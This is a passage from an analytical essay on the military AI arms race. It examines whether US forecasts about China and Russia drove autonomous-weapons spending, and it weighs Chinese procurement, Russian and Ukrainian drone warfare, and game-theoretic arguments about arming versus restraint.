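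Technology companies are a weak explanation for the Third Offset, since in 2014 most of them had little interest in selling to the military. Gentile and colleagues describe both this reluctance and the Pentagon's efforts to court Silicon Valley. The Pentagon opened an office to match commercial firms with military needs and copied the intelligence agencies' practice of investing in start-ups. The forecast came before these efforts and helped to create a group of companies that stood to gain from repeating it.

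By 2021 companies had a place in the discussion, as the Commission that asked for $40 billion included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and senior figures from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. They did not abstain on the chapters about AI and warfare or autonomous weapons. Company members had an opportunity to influence the report, and the abstentions show that they knew it, but this is not evidence that any of them wrote a forecast to suit an employer.

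AI companies also have a reason unrelated to weapons to talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that they and government officials invoke national security to weaken regulation. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Members of Congress make the same connection, including Senator Ted Cruz, whom Arbel and Tokson quote as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. A company could benefit from weaker regulation without selling anything to the Pentagon, so its rhetoric is poor evidence that the company is driving spending on drones.

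Drone makers have a more direct interest in warnings about China. DAWG works with them daily, and the Pentagon's 2027 request also included about $20 billion for an office that lends to manufacturers of critical technology. A start-up with one product and impatient investors has good reason to tell Congress that China is ahead. But the warning may still be true, and a company's profit motive does not show that officials would have decided differently without it.

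Other domestic interests push against autonomous weapons. Cheap drones compete for money with crewed ships and aircraft, which have established manufacturers, senior officers who made their careers in them, and factories in many congressional districts. The Strategic Capabilities Office kept its projects small partly because big requests had little chance of approval. When Work and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted more war games, they moved some of the services' money into a central fund to pay for them. In 2019 a Pentagon official tried to move the Strategic Capabilities Office under another agency. Senior leaders in the services resisted because they feared the office would become slower, and Congress sided with them.

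In 2026, Congress left most of the DAWG request out of its regular bills, and the Senate's appropriators were more generous to missile defence. This suggests that members of Congress were not the main force behind the money. Talk of a race is popular in Congress, but so far it has been more effective for opposing regulation than for funding drones.

### Telling a cause from a justification

An official who wants a weapon for other reasons will still mention China, because the argument works. A speech about rivals therefore fits both explanations. Other evidence is more useful:

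- **Timing.** A forecast cannot have caused a preference that the official already held.
- **Private reasons.** Officials who believe the forecast should use it among themselves, even where it is unwelcome.
- **Fit.** The programme should have features that would make little sense if the forecast were wrong.
- **Revision.** Spending should fall when the estimate of the rival's programme falls.

A forecast about China came nearly two decades before the Third Offset decision it supported. Gentile and colleagues trace Work's ideas to war games that his think tank ran for the Pentagon between 1995 and 2000, in which the opponent was modelled on a rising China and the players had partly autonomous vehicles. The forecast can look like a later justification for weapons Work already wanted if the history starts with his public advocacy. He published arguments for unmanned carrier aircraft in 2007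 and 2008, and in 2009 he told senators that the United States was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

The private record also suggests that Work was sincere. In 2014 his view of China as a competitor was close to heresy in the Pentagon, and the White House refused to call the country a potential adversary. The intelligence agencies had not agreed that it was one. They could see Chinese capabilities growing but not what China meant to do with them. If Work had only needed an excuse for the Third Offset, he would have picked a more popular one, so the forecast of Chinese military growth was probably a cause of the programme.

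The evidence that the forecast about Terminators shaped American programmes is weaker. Work asked his well-known question about them in May 2016, a year and a half after Hagel's announcement. He had warned in January 2014 that other countries might move to robotic warfare faster than the Pentagon, so the idea was there from the start, but it was one argument among several. The history relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the Third Offset and were proud of it. Much of the research planning is still classified, and documents from 2014 could change this judgement.

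The Commission argued against a ban by forecasting that Russia and China would act in bad faith. That forecast cannot have caused the United States to oppose a ban, because the government already opposed one before it appointed the commissioners, who wrote that they supported "the current U.S. policy". The effect of their call to be AI-ready is harder to judge, because it was advice and the Pentagon acted on it slowly.

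DAWG mostly continued an existing programme, and the case for expanding it relied on the war in Ukraine. Any part that forecasts about China played in its creation came mainly through Replicator. The administration had already cut back AI safety rules in the year before the January 2026 strategy. One of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind his predecessor's reporting requirements for AI companies, and an action plan called "Winning the Race" followed six months later. The strategy also gives no way to apply the test of revision. As Arbel and Tokson point out, a race in AI has no finish line, so no news about China would let the Pentagon conclude that it could slow down.

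Replicator is the only one of the five that comes close to passing as a decision to buy weapons. Hicks tied its size, deadline and theatre to an estimate of Chinese strength. The war in Ukraine would have been reason enough to buy drones, but not to buy them quickly for the Pacific. The evidence is still mostly public statements, and the test of revision cannot yet be applied because no one has lowered the estimate of China's fleet. Hicks's forecast was also about ships, missiles and people, so if China responded to Replicator by building autonomous drones, it would be joining a race but not fulfilling her forecast.

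## What China and Russia say, build and can observe

Chinese officials almost certainly noticed the announcement of Replicator, but it is much harder for them to find out what an American drone can do by itself. American officials have the same trouble with Chinese and Russian drones. The public evidence suggests that American programmes influenced and sped up China's work on military AI, though China also had strong reasons of its own. Russia developed its autonomous drones mostly as a result of the war in Ukraine.

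### Why autonomy is hard to observe

Russia's Lancet is a small attack drone that can circle until it finds a target. Human pilots steered early versions, but the drone has since gained autonomous targeting features, as The New York Times reported in *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* in April 2026. Counting the Lancets in a warehouse would not show how many of them could pick their own targets.

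Software can also change after foreigners have inspected an aircraft, so a correct assessment can become outdated within months. At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) displayed two attack drones, the Cloud Shadow-200 and Cloud Shadow-500. According to AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Global Times wrote that they could attack in autonomous swarms and that updates based on operational data could refine their abilities.

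Officials told The New York Times that intelligence officers from the United States, China and Russia watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals. These reveal more about hardware than about software. Stokes (2024) warned a congressional commission on China that military AI is "mostly intangible" and changes quickly, and that China keeps its own uses secret.

The overlap between civilian and military work adds to the uncertainty. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that state-owned companies still lead in selling AI to the Chinese military, but that newer commercial suppliers also play a substantial part. Some research institutions with no well-documented defence links also win contracts for plainly military products. A foreign agency would miss these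 suppliers if it watched only the known arms makers, but would greatly overestimate the programme if it counted every Chinese robotics firm as a military supplier.

At the Zhuhai air show in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, which drones can do by following routes planned in advance. The drones were shown destroying a missile launcher only in a separate animated film. Some of the systems at the 2026 show were still prototypes, and their makers had a commercial reason to bring them, because an air show is also a trade fair.

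One foreign defence executive at the 2026 show said that, despite doubts about untested Chinese technology, at some point "military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". A rough stag-hunt example shows how this assumption can lead a government to build. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a working swarm, and would build its own if the chance were above 30 percent. The rival then displays a swarm, which it would do 90 percent of the time if the swarm worked and 60 percent of the time if it didn't, since even a prototype impresses buyers and enemies. The display should raise the government's estimate only to 27 percent, which is still too low for it to build. But if the government assumes the swarm is real, its estimate rises to 100 percent and it builds.

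A government that was holding back on military AI would have trouble proving it, because restraint is no easier for rivals to observe than progress. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who helped create Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, told The New York Times that militaries risk fielding unsafe systems "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us".

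Observers who can't see a rival's software have to make assumptions about it. Some assume that the rival is like them, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Emelia Probasco of CSET said that the current version of Maven was "not rocket science" and that China probably already had something like it. Probasco also had Chinese procurement documents to go on, but without them the only basis for the claim would be that Americans can build such a system. People also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival is nothing like them. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, told Lawfare, a national security publication, that people in Washington believed China cared less than the United States about the risks of AI, but that their answers were never quite satisfying when Bresnick asked them why.

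### How far American programmes inspired Chinese doctrine

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (using AI across the armed forces). In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, to speed up intelligentization. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, found the PLA still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, with no formal AI strategy. The title refers to some Chinese military thinkers' prediction that combat will become too fast for humans to follow. If they are right, any military that keeps a person in charge of each attack will be too slow.

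Kania found that PLA researchers had closely tracked the Third Offset and feared a "generational gap" between the American and Chinese militaries, partly because the PLA had failed to keep up during the earlier revolution in information technology. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, collected 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Interest was minimal until 2015, soon after Hagel announced the Third Offset, and then grew quickly. Ninety articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. One author, from a state-owned electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

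Zeng concludes that anxiety in the United States and China has pushed each to invest more, and warns that the result could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is the best evidence that American announcements produced a Chinese response, but it has some weaknesses.

The first is the Go match in the spring of 2016 in which AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held high-level seminars about the match. Kania thought it had deeply influenced Chinese ideas about AI in war, and the most cited of Zeng's 140 articles is about AlphaGo. DeepMind was not making a forecast about anyone's weapons, and Chinese officers would have watched the match even if the Pentagon had never announced an offset strategy. The match and the announcement came within a year and a half of each other, so a count of articles can't separate their effects.

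PLA writers also cite American ideas out of both fear and imitation. Zeng describes the United States as a role model for the PLA as well as a rival, and an officer may borrow an American idea because it seems good rather than in response to a threat.

The writers had an interest in the answer, since most of them worked for military institutes, universities or companies, much like the Americans who warn Congress about China. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET study based on 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Chinese experts frequently used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and investment. The study found no clear answer to the key question of whether China would slow down if the United States did.

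China appears to be reacting to the United States if the history begins in 2014, and the reverse if it begins ten years earlier. The Third Offset was a reaction to Chinese and Russian advances, as a Hoover Institution essay points out. Kania traces China's side back to the 1990s, when the PLA began developing "trump card" weapons to exploit weak points in American forces.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

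Procurement records are better evidence than journal articles, because a military that asks for bids at least intends to spend money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests related to AI that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Most had relatively small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

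Some requests closely resemble American programmes. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the CSET researchers' *Foreign Affairs* essay based on the same research, compares the PLA's requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones to Replicator. The New York Times reports that China also tried to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American system designed to let a drone on one side of the world cue a strike from the other. Such specific copying is strong evidence that Chinese officials observed American programmes and wanted their own versions, but weaker evidence that they would have bought nothing similar without the American example. By 2023 anyone following the war in Ukraine had a reason to want cheap drones. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, drew lessons from that war, citing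 Ukraine's Delta battlefield data system and warning that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command.

The requests also point to other motives. Many were for ways to detect American submarines and ships or to counter American satellites, which are older American strengths, not autonomous weapons. Hicks similarly presented Replicator's drones as an answer to Chinese ships and missiles. If both governments reason this way, their rivalry can lead each to build an autonomous arsenal even though neither does so because it expects the other to have one.

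Taiwan gives China another reason to develop autonomous weapons. *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in The Diplomat that cites a CSET report, examines PLA-linked research on lethal, autonomous drone swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a war over Taiwan. China would want to be able to fight there even if the Pentagon cancelled every drone programme, though its plans also have to allow for American intervention.

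A third motive is the PLA's distrust of its own officers, who have little combat experience. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that Chinese leaders see AI as a way to make up for this. Work had made a similar argument about authoritarian governments in general. But distrust can also work against autonomy, because a party that doesn't trust its officers may not trust drones either. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Many of the experts worried that unreliable AI would kill civilians, hit Chinese forces or escalate a war.

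Probasco and colleagues saw only unclassified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems in them, and set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later study. They also could not tell which projects led to anything the PLA adopted. The available counts do not measure growth. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020, and a later CSET report covered 2,857 from 2023 and 2024, but the first count included only one year and only equipment.

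### The Beijing parade and the American response

In September 2025 Xi, Vladimir Putin and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, watched a military parade in Beijing. It included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and several models of drone aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for combat drones was behind China's, three American defence and intelligence officials told The New York Times. They also thought that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

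At least one of the drone aircraft in the parade was carried on a truck. That proves the airframe exists, and its size and shape give clues to its range and payload, but seeing an aircraft on a truck doesn't show whether it can fly a combat mission without a pilot. The Pentagon may also have had secret intelligence.

American officials then pressed defence companies to do more. In March 2026 Anduril began making the Fury, a self-flying drone similar to those in the parade, at a new factory in Ohio. Production started three months ahead of schedule, and one defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

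This is an unusually clear public case of observation followed by response, and here the United States was the one responding. Production was already scheduled, so the parade did not create the programme. At most it brought production forward by three months, and some of that may be because the work went well. An earlier start counts under the test for a self-reinforcing forecast, but three months is a small effect.

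### What Chinese officials say about a race

In 2019 Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, reported that Chinese officials increasingly saw an AI arms race as a threat to peace. One official described how using a drone could lead to unintended escalation. Zeng told a committee of the UK Parliament that China had repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. When The New York Times asked about the build-up, a Chinese embassy spokesman said that China had called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

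On 6 December 2026 the PLA Air Force held a seminar in Zhuhai for representatives of more than 30 countries. People's Daily Online's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that the air force expressed support for the "peaceful development" of unmanned intelligent technologies. The air show, with its attack swarms, was due to open there the next day.

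A rival can learn little from public statements like these. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states that are certain to build send the same friendly message as peaceful ones. Chinese specialists' writing for each other is more informative, though censorship limits what they can publish. The experts in CSET's 58 articles believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could lead to miscalculation or escalation. So the worry is probably sincere, at least among experts. But a government in a stag hunt can fear a race and still build if it expects its rival to.

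### Russia's robots before and after 2022

According to The New York Times, Russian military planners set a goal in 2014 of making 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Others describe the target as 30 percent robotic, which is much easier to meet because it includes machines that people steer by remote control. "Combat power" could also refer to vehicles, firepower or missions, so a planner could claim success or failure depending on which was counted.

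The early results were poor. An unmanned armed vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share Russia reached by 2025, but nothing it fielded before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that it was close.

The war produced much more, but as large numbers of cheap drones instead of robot tanks. Besides the Lancet and the V2U, Russia has been expanding its use of first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through a camera feed. In August 2026 the deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said the military was paying special attention to AI modules that let such drones find and hit targets by themselves, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

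Russia then created the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, a step that Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) ranks among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024 and 2025. By November 2026 Russia was also expanding a separate Unmanned Systems Forces, according to *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the defence ministry gives drone developers access to combat data they can use to train AI. China can't easily get data like this because it has little recent combat experience.

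There is some evidence that Russia was responding to the United States before the war. Gerasimov asked how to fight "a robotized enemy". The 30 percent target dates from the same year as the Third Offset, but Hagel announced the Third Offset only that autumn, and planners rarely write a ten-year target in a few weeks. They were more likely reacting to a decade of American drone use, or following a general fashion for military robots.

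After 2022, there is little need to cite the United States to explain why Russia pursued autonomous weapons. Russia was fighting Ukraine, which used drones in huge numbers and jammed Russian ones, and it was losing soldiers it would rather have replaced with machines. The two countries were certainly reacting to each other, but they were reacting to weapons they met every day rather than to forecasts. Americans who predicted in 2015 that Russia would have autonomous weapons within about ten years were right, but mainly because of the war, which their forecast did not cause.

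### How accurate the forecasts were

A CSET study found that Chinese experts credited the United States with more military AI than public reports supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending. The study compared this with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

Many Americans overestimated China's progress in AI. Zeng describes a popular view in Washington that China had already won the AI race, and the Pentagon's former software chief said so in 2021. Yet Chinese experts writing between 2020 and 2022 thought their own military was behind, and complained about poor data, weak testing and a shortage of high-end sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that American fears of China, like earlier fears of the Soviet Union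 and of Japan's economy, reflected America's insecurity about itself.

A forecast can also become more alarming as people repeat it. Kania wrote that China still lagged behind the United States in cutting-edge research and that its officers probably disagreed with each other about AI. But Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US*, a trade-press article about the study, described a Chinese AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030".

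If each side thinks it is behind, the situation resembles the Richardson example in which both countries overestimate each other and end up with larger arsenals. But both sides could also be right. The United States may lead in software and combat experience while China leads in manufacturing. The New York Times reports that China can produce autonomous weapons on a scale the Pentagon cannot match. The assessments also come from different years, so Chinese experts could have been right in 2021 that the PLA was behind, and Pentagon officials right in 2025 that it was ahead in one type of drone.

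Sceptics made mistakes in the other direction. Pascal and Hwang expected that, for the foreseeable future, AI would probably bring only incremental improvements to drones and other existing systems. Russia was the bigger surprise, because it was weak in commercial AI and its robot vehicle had failed in Syria. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, describes a Russian drone that had no connection to its operator, chose its own targets and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Earlier reports about the V2U make it doubtful that this drone was the first.

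On the whole, forecasters seem to have overestimated ambitious official plans and underestimated cheap drones. AVIC's new production lines may be the next test of their forecasts. Global Times reported in December 2026 that the company had designed the lines to make 10,000 Cloud Shadow drones a year, with a possible maximum of 100,000. Replicator showed that planned numbers are a poor guide to deliveries, so AVIC may not make even 10,000 a year. An American planner who prepares for the maximum will be preparing for ten times that number.

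## The argument that under-investment is the greater danger

An American planner who prepares for 100,000 Chinese drones a year and faces 10,000 has wasted money, but one who makes the opposite mistake may lose a war. People who want more spending on autonomous weapons can therefore accept that forecasts about rivals are often wrong, and even that acting on them makes rivals arm faster, and still conclude that too little investment is worse than too much. The argument is very strong for Ukraine. For the United States and China, it gives good reasons to fund research and defences against drones, but much weaker reasons to put autonomous weapons into service early.

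### The premises

The argument has three premises: rivals may build autonomous weapons whatever a state does, a state without them could lose a war or become more likely to be attacked, and catching up takes years. If all three are true, a government has to invest before it knows what its rivals will do. American officials including Frank Kendall and Pete Hegseth have made versions of this argument.

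The first claim has good support, because the war in Ukraine and a possible war over Taiwan give Russia and China reasons to build autonomous weapons regardless of what the United States does. The ingredients are also easy to get. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, lists drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and open-source AI models, and doubts that the major powers could fully control them even if they agreed to try.

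Ferguson also makes the boldest case for the second claim, arguing that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran because it lacked large AI-enabled drone and anti-drone forces. He writes that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open, but no one can test this. He also blames the Pentagon's attachment to expensive crewed ships and aircraft, so his essay supports shifting military spending as much as increasing it. He argues more convincingly that people can't react fast enough to stop an attack by 10,000 drones. A state without automated defences might therefore have no way to stop one, and a rival that knew this might be more willing to start a war. Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s is the usual historical warning.

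How long a state needs to catch up depends on what it is missing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that the American F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment. But Ferguson himself describes Ukrainian product cycles of a few weeks for cheap drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It found that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks and that soldiers learn to use autonomous features in a day or less.

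A government that waits can probably copy a good drone design, but factories, suppliers and combat data take longer to acquire, so it may not be able to make a million drones. A Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. China restricts sales of important drone parts to Ukraine, and a country that depends on such parts can't replace them in a few weeks. Encryption also makes targeting software much harder to copy than an airframe.

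### Glaser's conditions for arming

These premises show that a state might need to arm, but not when it should. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser tries to answer that question for states that want only security by separating a state's circumstances from its decision. If the circumstances require a build-up, arming is the best policy even if it provokes a war. If they don't, the build-up makes the state less safe and war more likely than it needed to be.

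In an article for GW Research (2011), Glaser explains what a state should consider:

- **Its own motives.** A state may want only to keep what it has, or it may want to expand.
- **Its material situation.** This includes its power relative to the rival and how easy it is to attack or defend. Oceans and nuclear weapons both favour defence, so a weaker state that has them can hold off a stronger one.
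- **What it knows about the rival's motives.** A rival may be greedy, meaning that it wants to change the status quo, or it may be arming out of fear.

Arming makes most sense for a state that is weak, easy to attack and fairly sure that its rival is greedy. When defence is easy and the rival is probably afraid, restraint makes most sense, because the rival is likely to return a cooperative gesture and so reveal its own intentions. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that deterrence is the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state, but that a government facing an insecure one has to reckon with the security dilemma.

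Ukraine meets every condition for arming. It has a long land border with a larger country that has invaded it, and it has no nuclear weapons. The United States and China are in nearly the opposite position. Glaser judged in 2011 that the Pacific and their nuclear arsenals would let both protect their vital interests as China rose, and named Taiwan as the most volatile point between them. Relations have worsened since then, but the ocean and the arsenals remain. By this reasoning, the American case for autonomous weapons rests mostly on Taiwan, where cheap drones could matter a great deal and nuclear weapons are a less believable threat.

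Glaser argues that arms races can be justified, but considers three large build-ups mistakes: Germany's navy before the First World War, Japan's navy from the 1930s, and American multiple-warhead missiles from the 1970s. In a review for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Thomas Pankratz was surprised that nearly all the states in Glaser's 2004 article had made themselves less secure by arming. But those were famous races, and a state that armed just enough to prevent a war would be less likely to appear in such a list. Pankratz also objected that the cases involve great powers of similar strength, so they offer little guidance to small and medium-sized states like Ukraine.

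Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, criticized Glaser's theory. If one government accepts Glaser's advice and competes only as much as it must, it will live for some time among states that still behave recklessly, because the others won't all change at once. Mearsheimer concluded that its best protection is to be much stronger than they are. A reckless state is less likely to attack a far stronger one, and if it does, the stronger state can win without waiting for unreliable allies.

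This is probably the best theoretical case for arming before knowing a rival's motives. Mearsheimer admits that the build-up will probably make reckless rivals feel more threatened and act more aggressively. He also says that such states are harder to deter, which makes extra weapons more useful for winning a war than for preventing one.

### What jamming did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives a reason to invest that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Russian jamming made self-guiding drones worth having whether or not Russia had them too.

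According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable targets with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot loses control of the drone just before impact. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot chooses a target from outside that radius, a small onboard computer locks on to its image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Onboard software can now typically recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat. The guidance also helps where there are no enemy jammers, since hills block radio signals, video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones.

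In 2024, according to the Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units' hit rates with first-person-view drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and to as little as 10 percent for new pilots. The official expected hit rates of about 80 percent with AI. CSIS's interviews suggest a similar improvement, from 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation to 70 to 80 percent with it. A unit could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. On those figures, a guided drone could cost four times as much as an ordinary one and still be no more expensive per target. But these are estimates from soldiers and from companies that sell the equipment, not results of controlled trials.

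The record of the German company Helsing's drones is better documented and much less consistent. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relayed reports that the HX-2 had achieved a perfect score on a German range, and later cited an Axios account of a US Army exercise in Lithuania. Militarnyi summarised an investigation by the German newspaper Die Welt into the HX-2's performance in Ukraine. The figure for the older HF-1 comes from a Ukrainian sergeant interviewed for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

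| Drone and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| HX-2, German range, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches |
| HX-2, exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and two near-misses from 17 drones |
| HX-2, combat conditions in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases |
| HF-1, front line near Pokrovsk | More than 50 percent of targets |

Fourteen cases are too few to establish a hit rate, because five hits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. The failures had mostly technical causes, such as unstable video, rather than Russian air defences. According to a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw and the Kyiv Post described, only a quarter of the HX-2s in one regiment's front-line tests could launch, and the drones lacked the AI components they needed for their promised guidance. If those components were missing, the tests were a poor trial of autonomous guidance. Helsing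 (2026) replied that the same unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that the company was delivering several hundred a month.

Guidance has limits even when it works. DW's reporter watched a crew abandon an HX-2 mission when the sky clouded over, and the commander said the drone was still vulnerable to electronic warfare. Army Recognition reports that decoys and camouflage can also defeat it.

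Even so, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it made that year. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a pilot who hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away and said that this would have been impossible without the extra guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. From spring 2026, the larger drones were hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

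Axe puts Ukraine's yearly output at millions of short-range drones and tens of thousands of these "middle-strike" ones. For long-range drones, Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports an average of 300 a day and a plan for 1,000. There seems to be no recent public count of how many have AI guidance. Autonomy is also spreading to ground robots. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) cites combat units' statistics suggesting that one company's module saves more than 30 percent of the robots.

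Other solutions to jamming need no autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives off no signal to jam. Their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. One Ukrainian pilot, who expected cables to become more common, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw" and handled moving targets badly. Russia's guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers credit better satellite equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

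Most of the Ukrainian evidence is also about drones that are only semi-autonomous under the American directive. The HX-2 can find targets by itself, but a pilot confirms the target before the drone attacks, and CSIS found in its interviews that people still decided whether to engage. The remaining step may be small. CSIS describes a company, ZIR, that was developing drones that could search an area, choose a target and attack with no link to a pilot. The war is strong evidence that self-guidance is worth having, but so far it shows much less about how much an army gains by also removing the pilot's choice of target.

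### Does restraint change what the rival does?

Critics of investment can accept all the Ukrainian evidence. Their central objection is that the first premise is wrong in peacetime, because a rival's chance of building autonomous weapons depends partly on what one's own government does.

In a stag hunt, whether a state should build a weapon can depend on whether its rival responds to what it does. Suppose building the weapon lowers the state's payoff by 4, having it alone adds 0.5, and being caught without it subtracts 12. If the rival has a 35 percent chance of building whatever the state does, the state's expected loss is 3.68 if it builds (4 minus 65 percent of 0.5) and 4.2 if it abstains (35 percent of 12), so it should build. But if the rival responds, with a 25 percent chance of building when it sees restraint and a 90 percent chance when it sees a build-up, the expected loss is 3.95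 from building and 3.0 from abstaining, so the state should abstain.

Hedging adds a third choice. Suppose again that research halves the loss to 6, but now count its price, say 1.

| Choice | Rival's chance of building | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's chance is fixed** | | |
| Build | 35% | 3.68 |
| Abstain | 35% | 4.20 |
| Research only | 35% | 3.10 |
| **Rival responds** | | |
| Build | 90% | 3.95 |
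| Abstain visibly | 25% | 3.00 |
| Research only, and the rival sees restraint | 25% | 2.50 |
| Research only, and the rival sees a full programme | 90% | 6.40 |

If the rival's chance of building is fixed at 35 percent, research is better than either building or abstaining, and the same is true for any fixed chance between about 17 and 45 percent. If the rival responds to what the state does, research can be the best choice or the worst. It beats visible abstention as long as it doesn't push the rival's chance of building above 33 percent. If the rival mistakes the research program for an arsenal, the state faces a probable threat with only half the protection it needs. A government that hedges with research therefore has a strong interest in showing the rival the program's limits, which is hard to do with software.

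The 90 percent figure matters less than it seems, because building leads to a loss of between 3.5 and 4 in this model whatever the rival does. The choice depends mainly on how likely the rival is to build after seeing restraint, and abstaining is better if that probability is below about 33 percent. If a government starts from an estimate of 35 percent, restraint has to lower it only slightly, but from 60 percent restraint would have to cut it almost in half, which is a lot to expect from a gesture.

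No one has measured how much one state's choices affect whether a rival builds autonomous weapons. The effect hardly matters for Ukraine, since Ukrainian restraint would not have stopped Russia from building drones. China is a harder case, because American choices probably have some influence there, but its other motives would make it likely to build the weapons anyway. Mearsheimer doubts that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, while Glaser thinks a state can do so by reciprocating cooperation. I think Mearsheimer's doubt is more justified than usual for weapons whose autonomy is mostly in their software.

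The model also understates the danger of building, because it assumes that a state with the weapon loses nothing when its rival has it too. Suppose each side loses another 2 when both are armed, through accidents and wars that start more easily. If the rival's chance stays fixed at 35 percent, building now leads to a loss of 4.38, which is worse than abstaining. If building also raises that chance to 90 percent, the loss is 5.75. The case for investing quickly therefore depends heavily on how large these extra dangers are.

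### What haste costs

Scharre's example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Engineers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the programme flew only 33. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed because of vortex ring state, killing 19 people. Four crashes during development killed 30 in all. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

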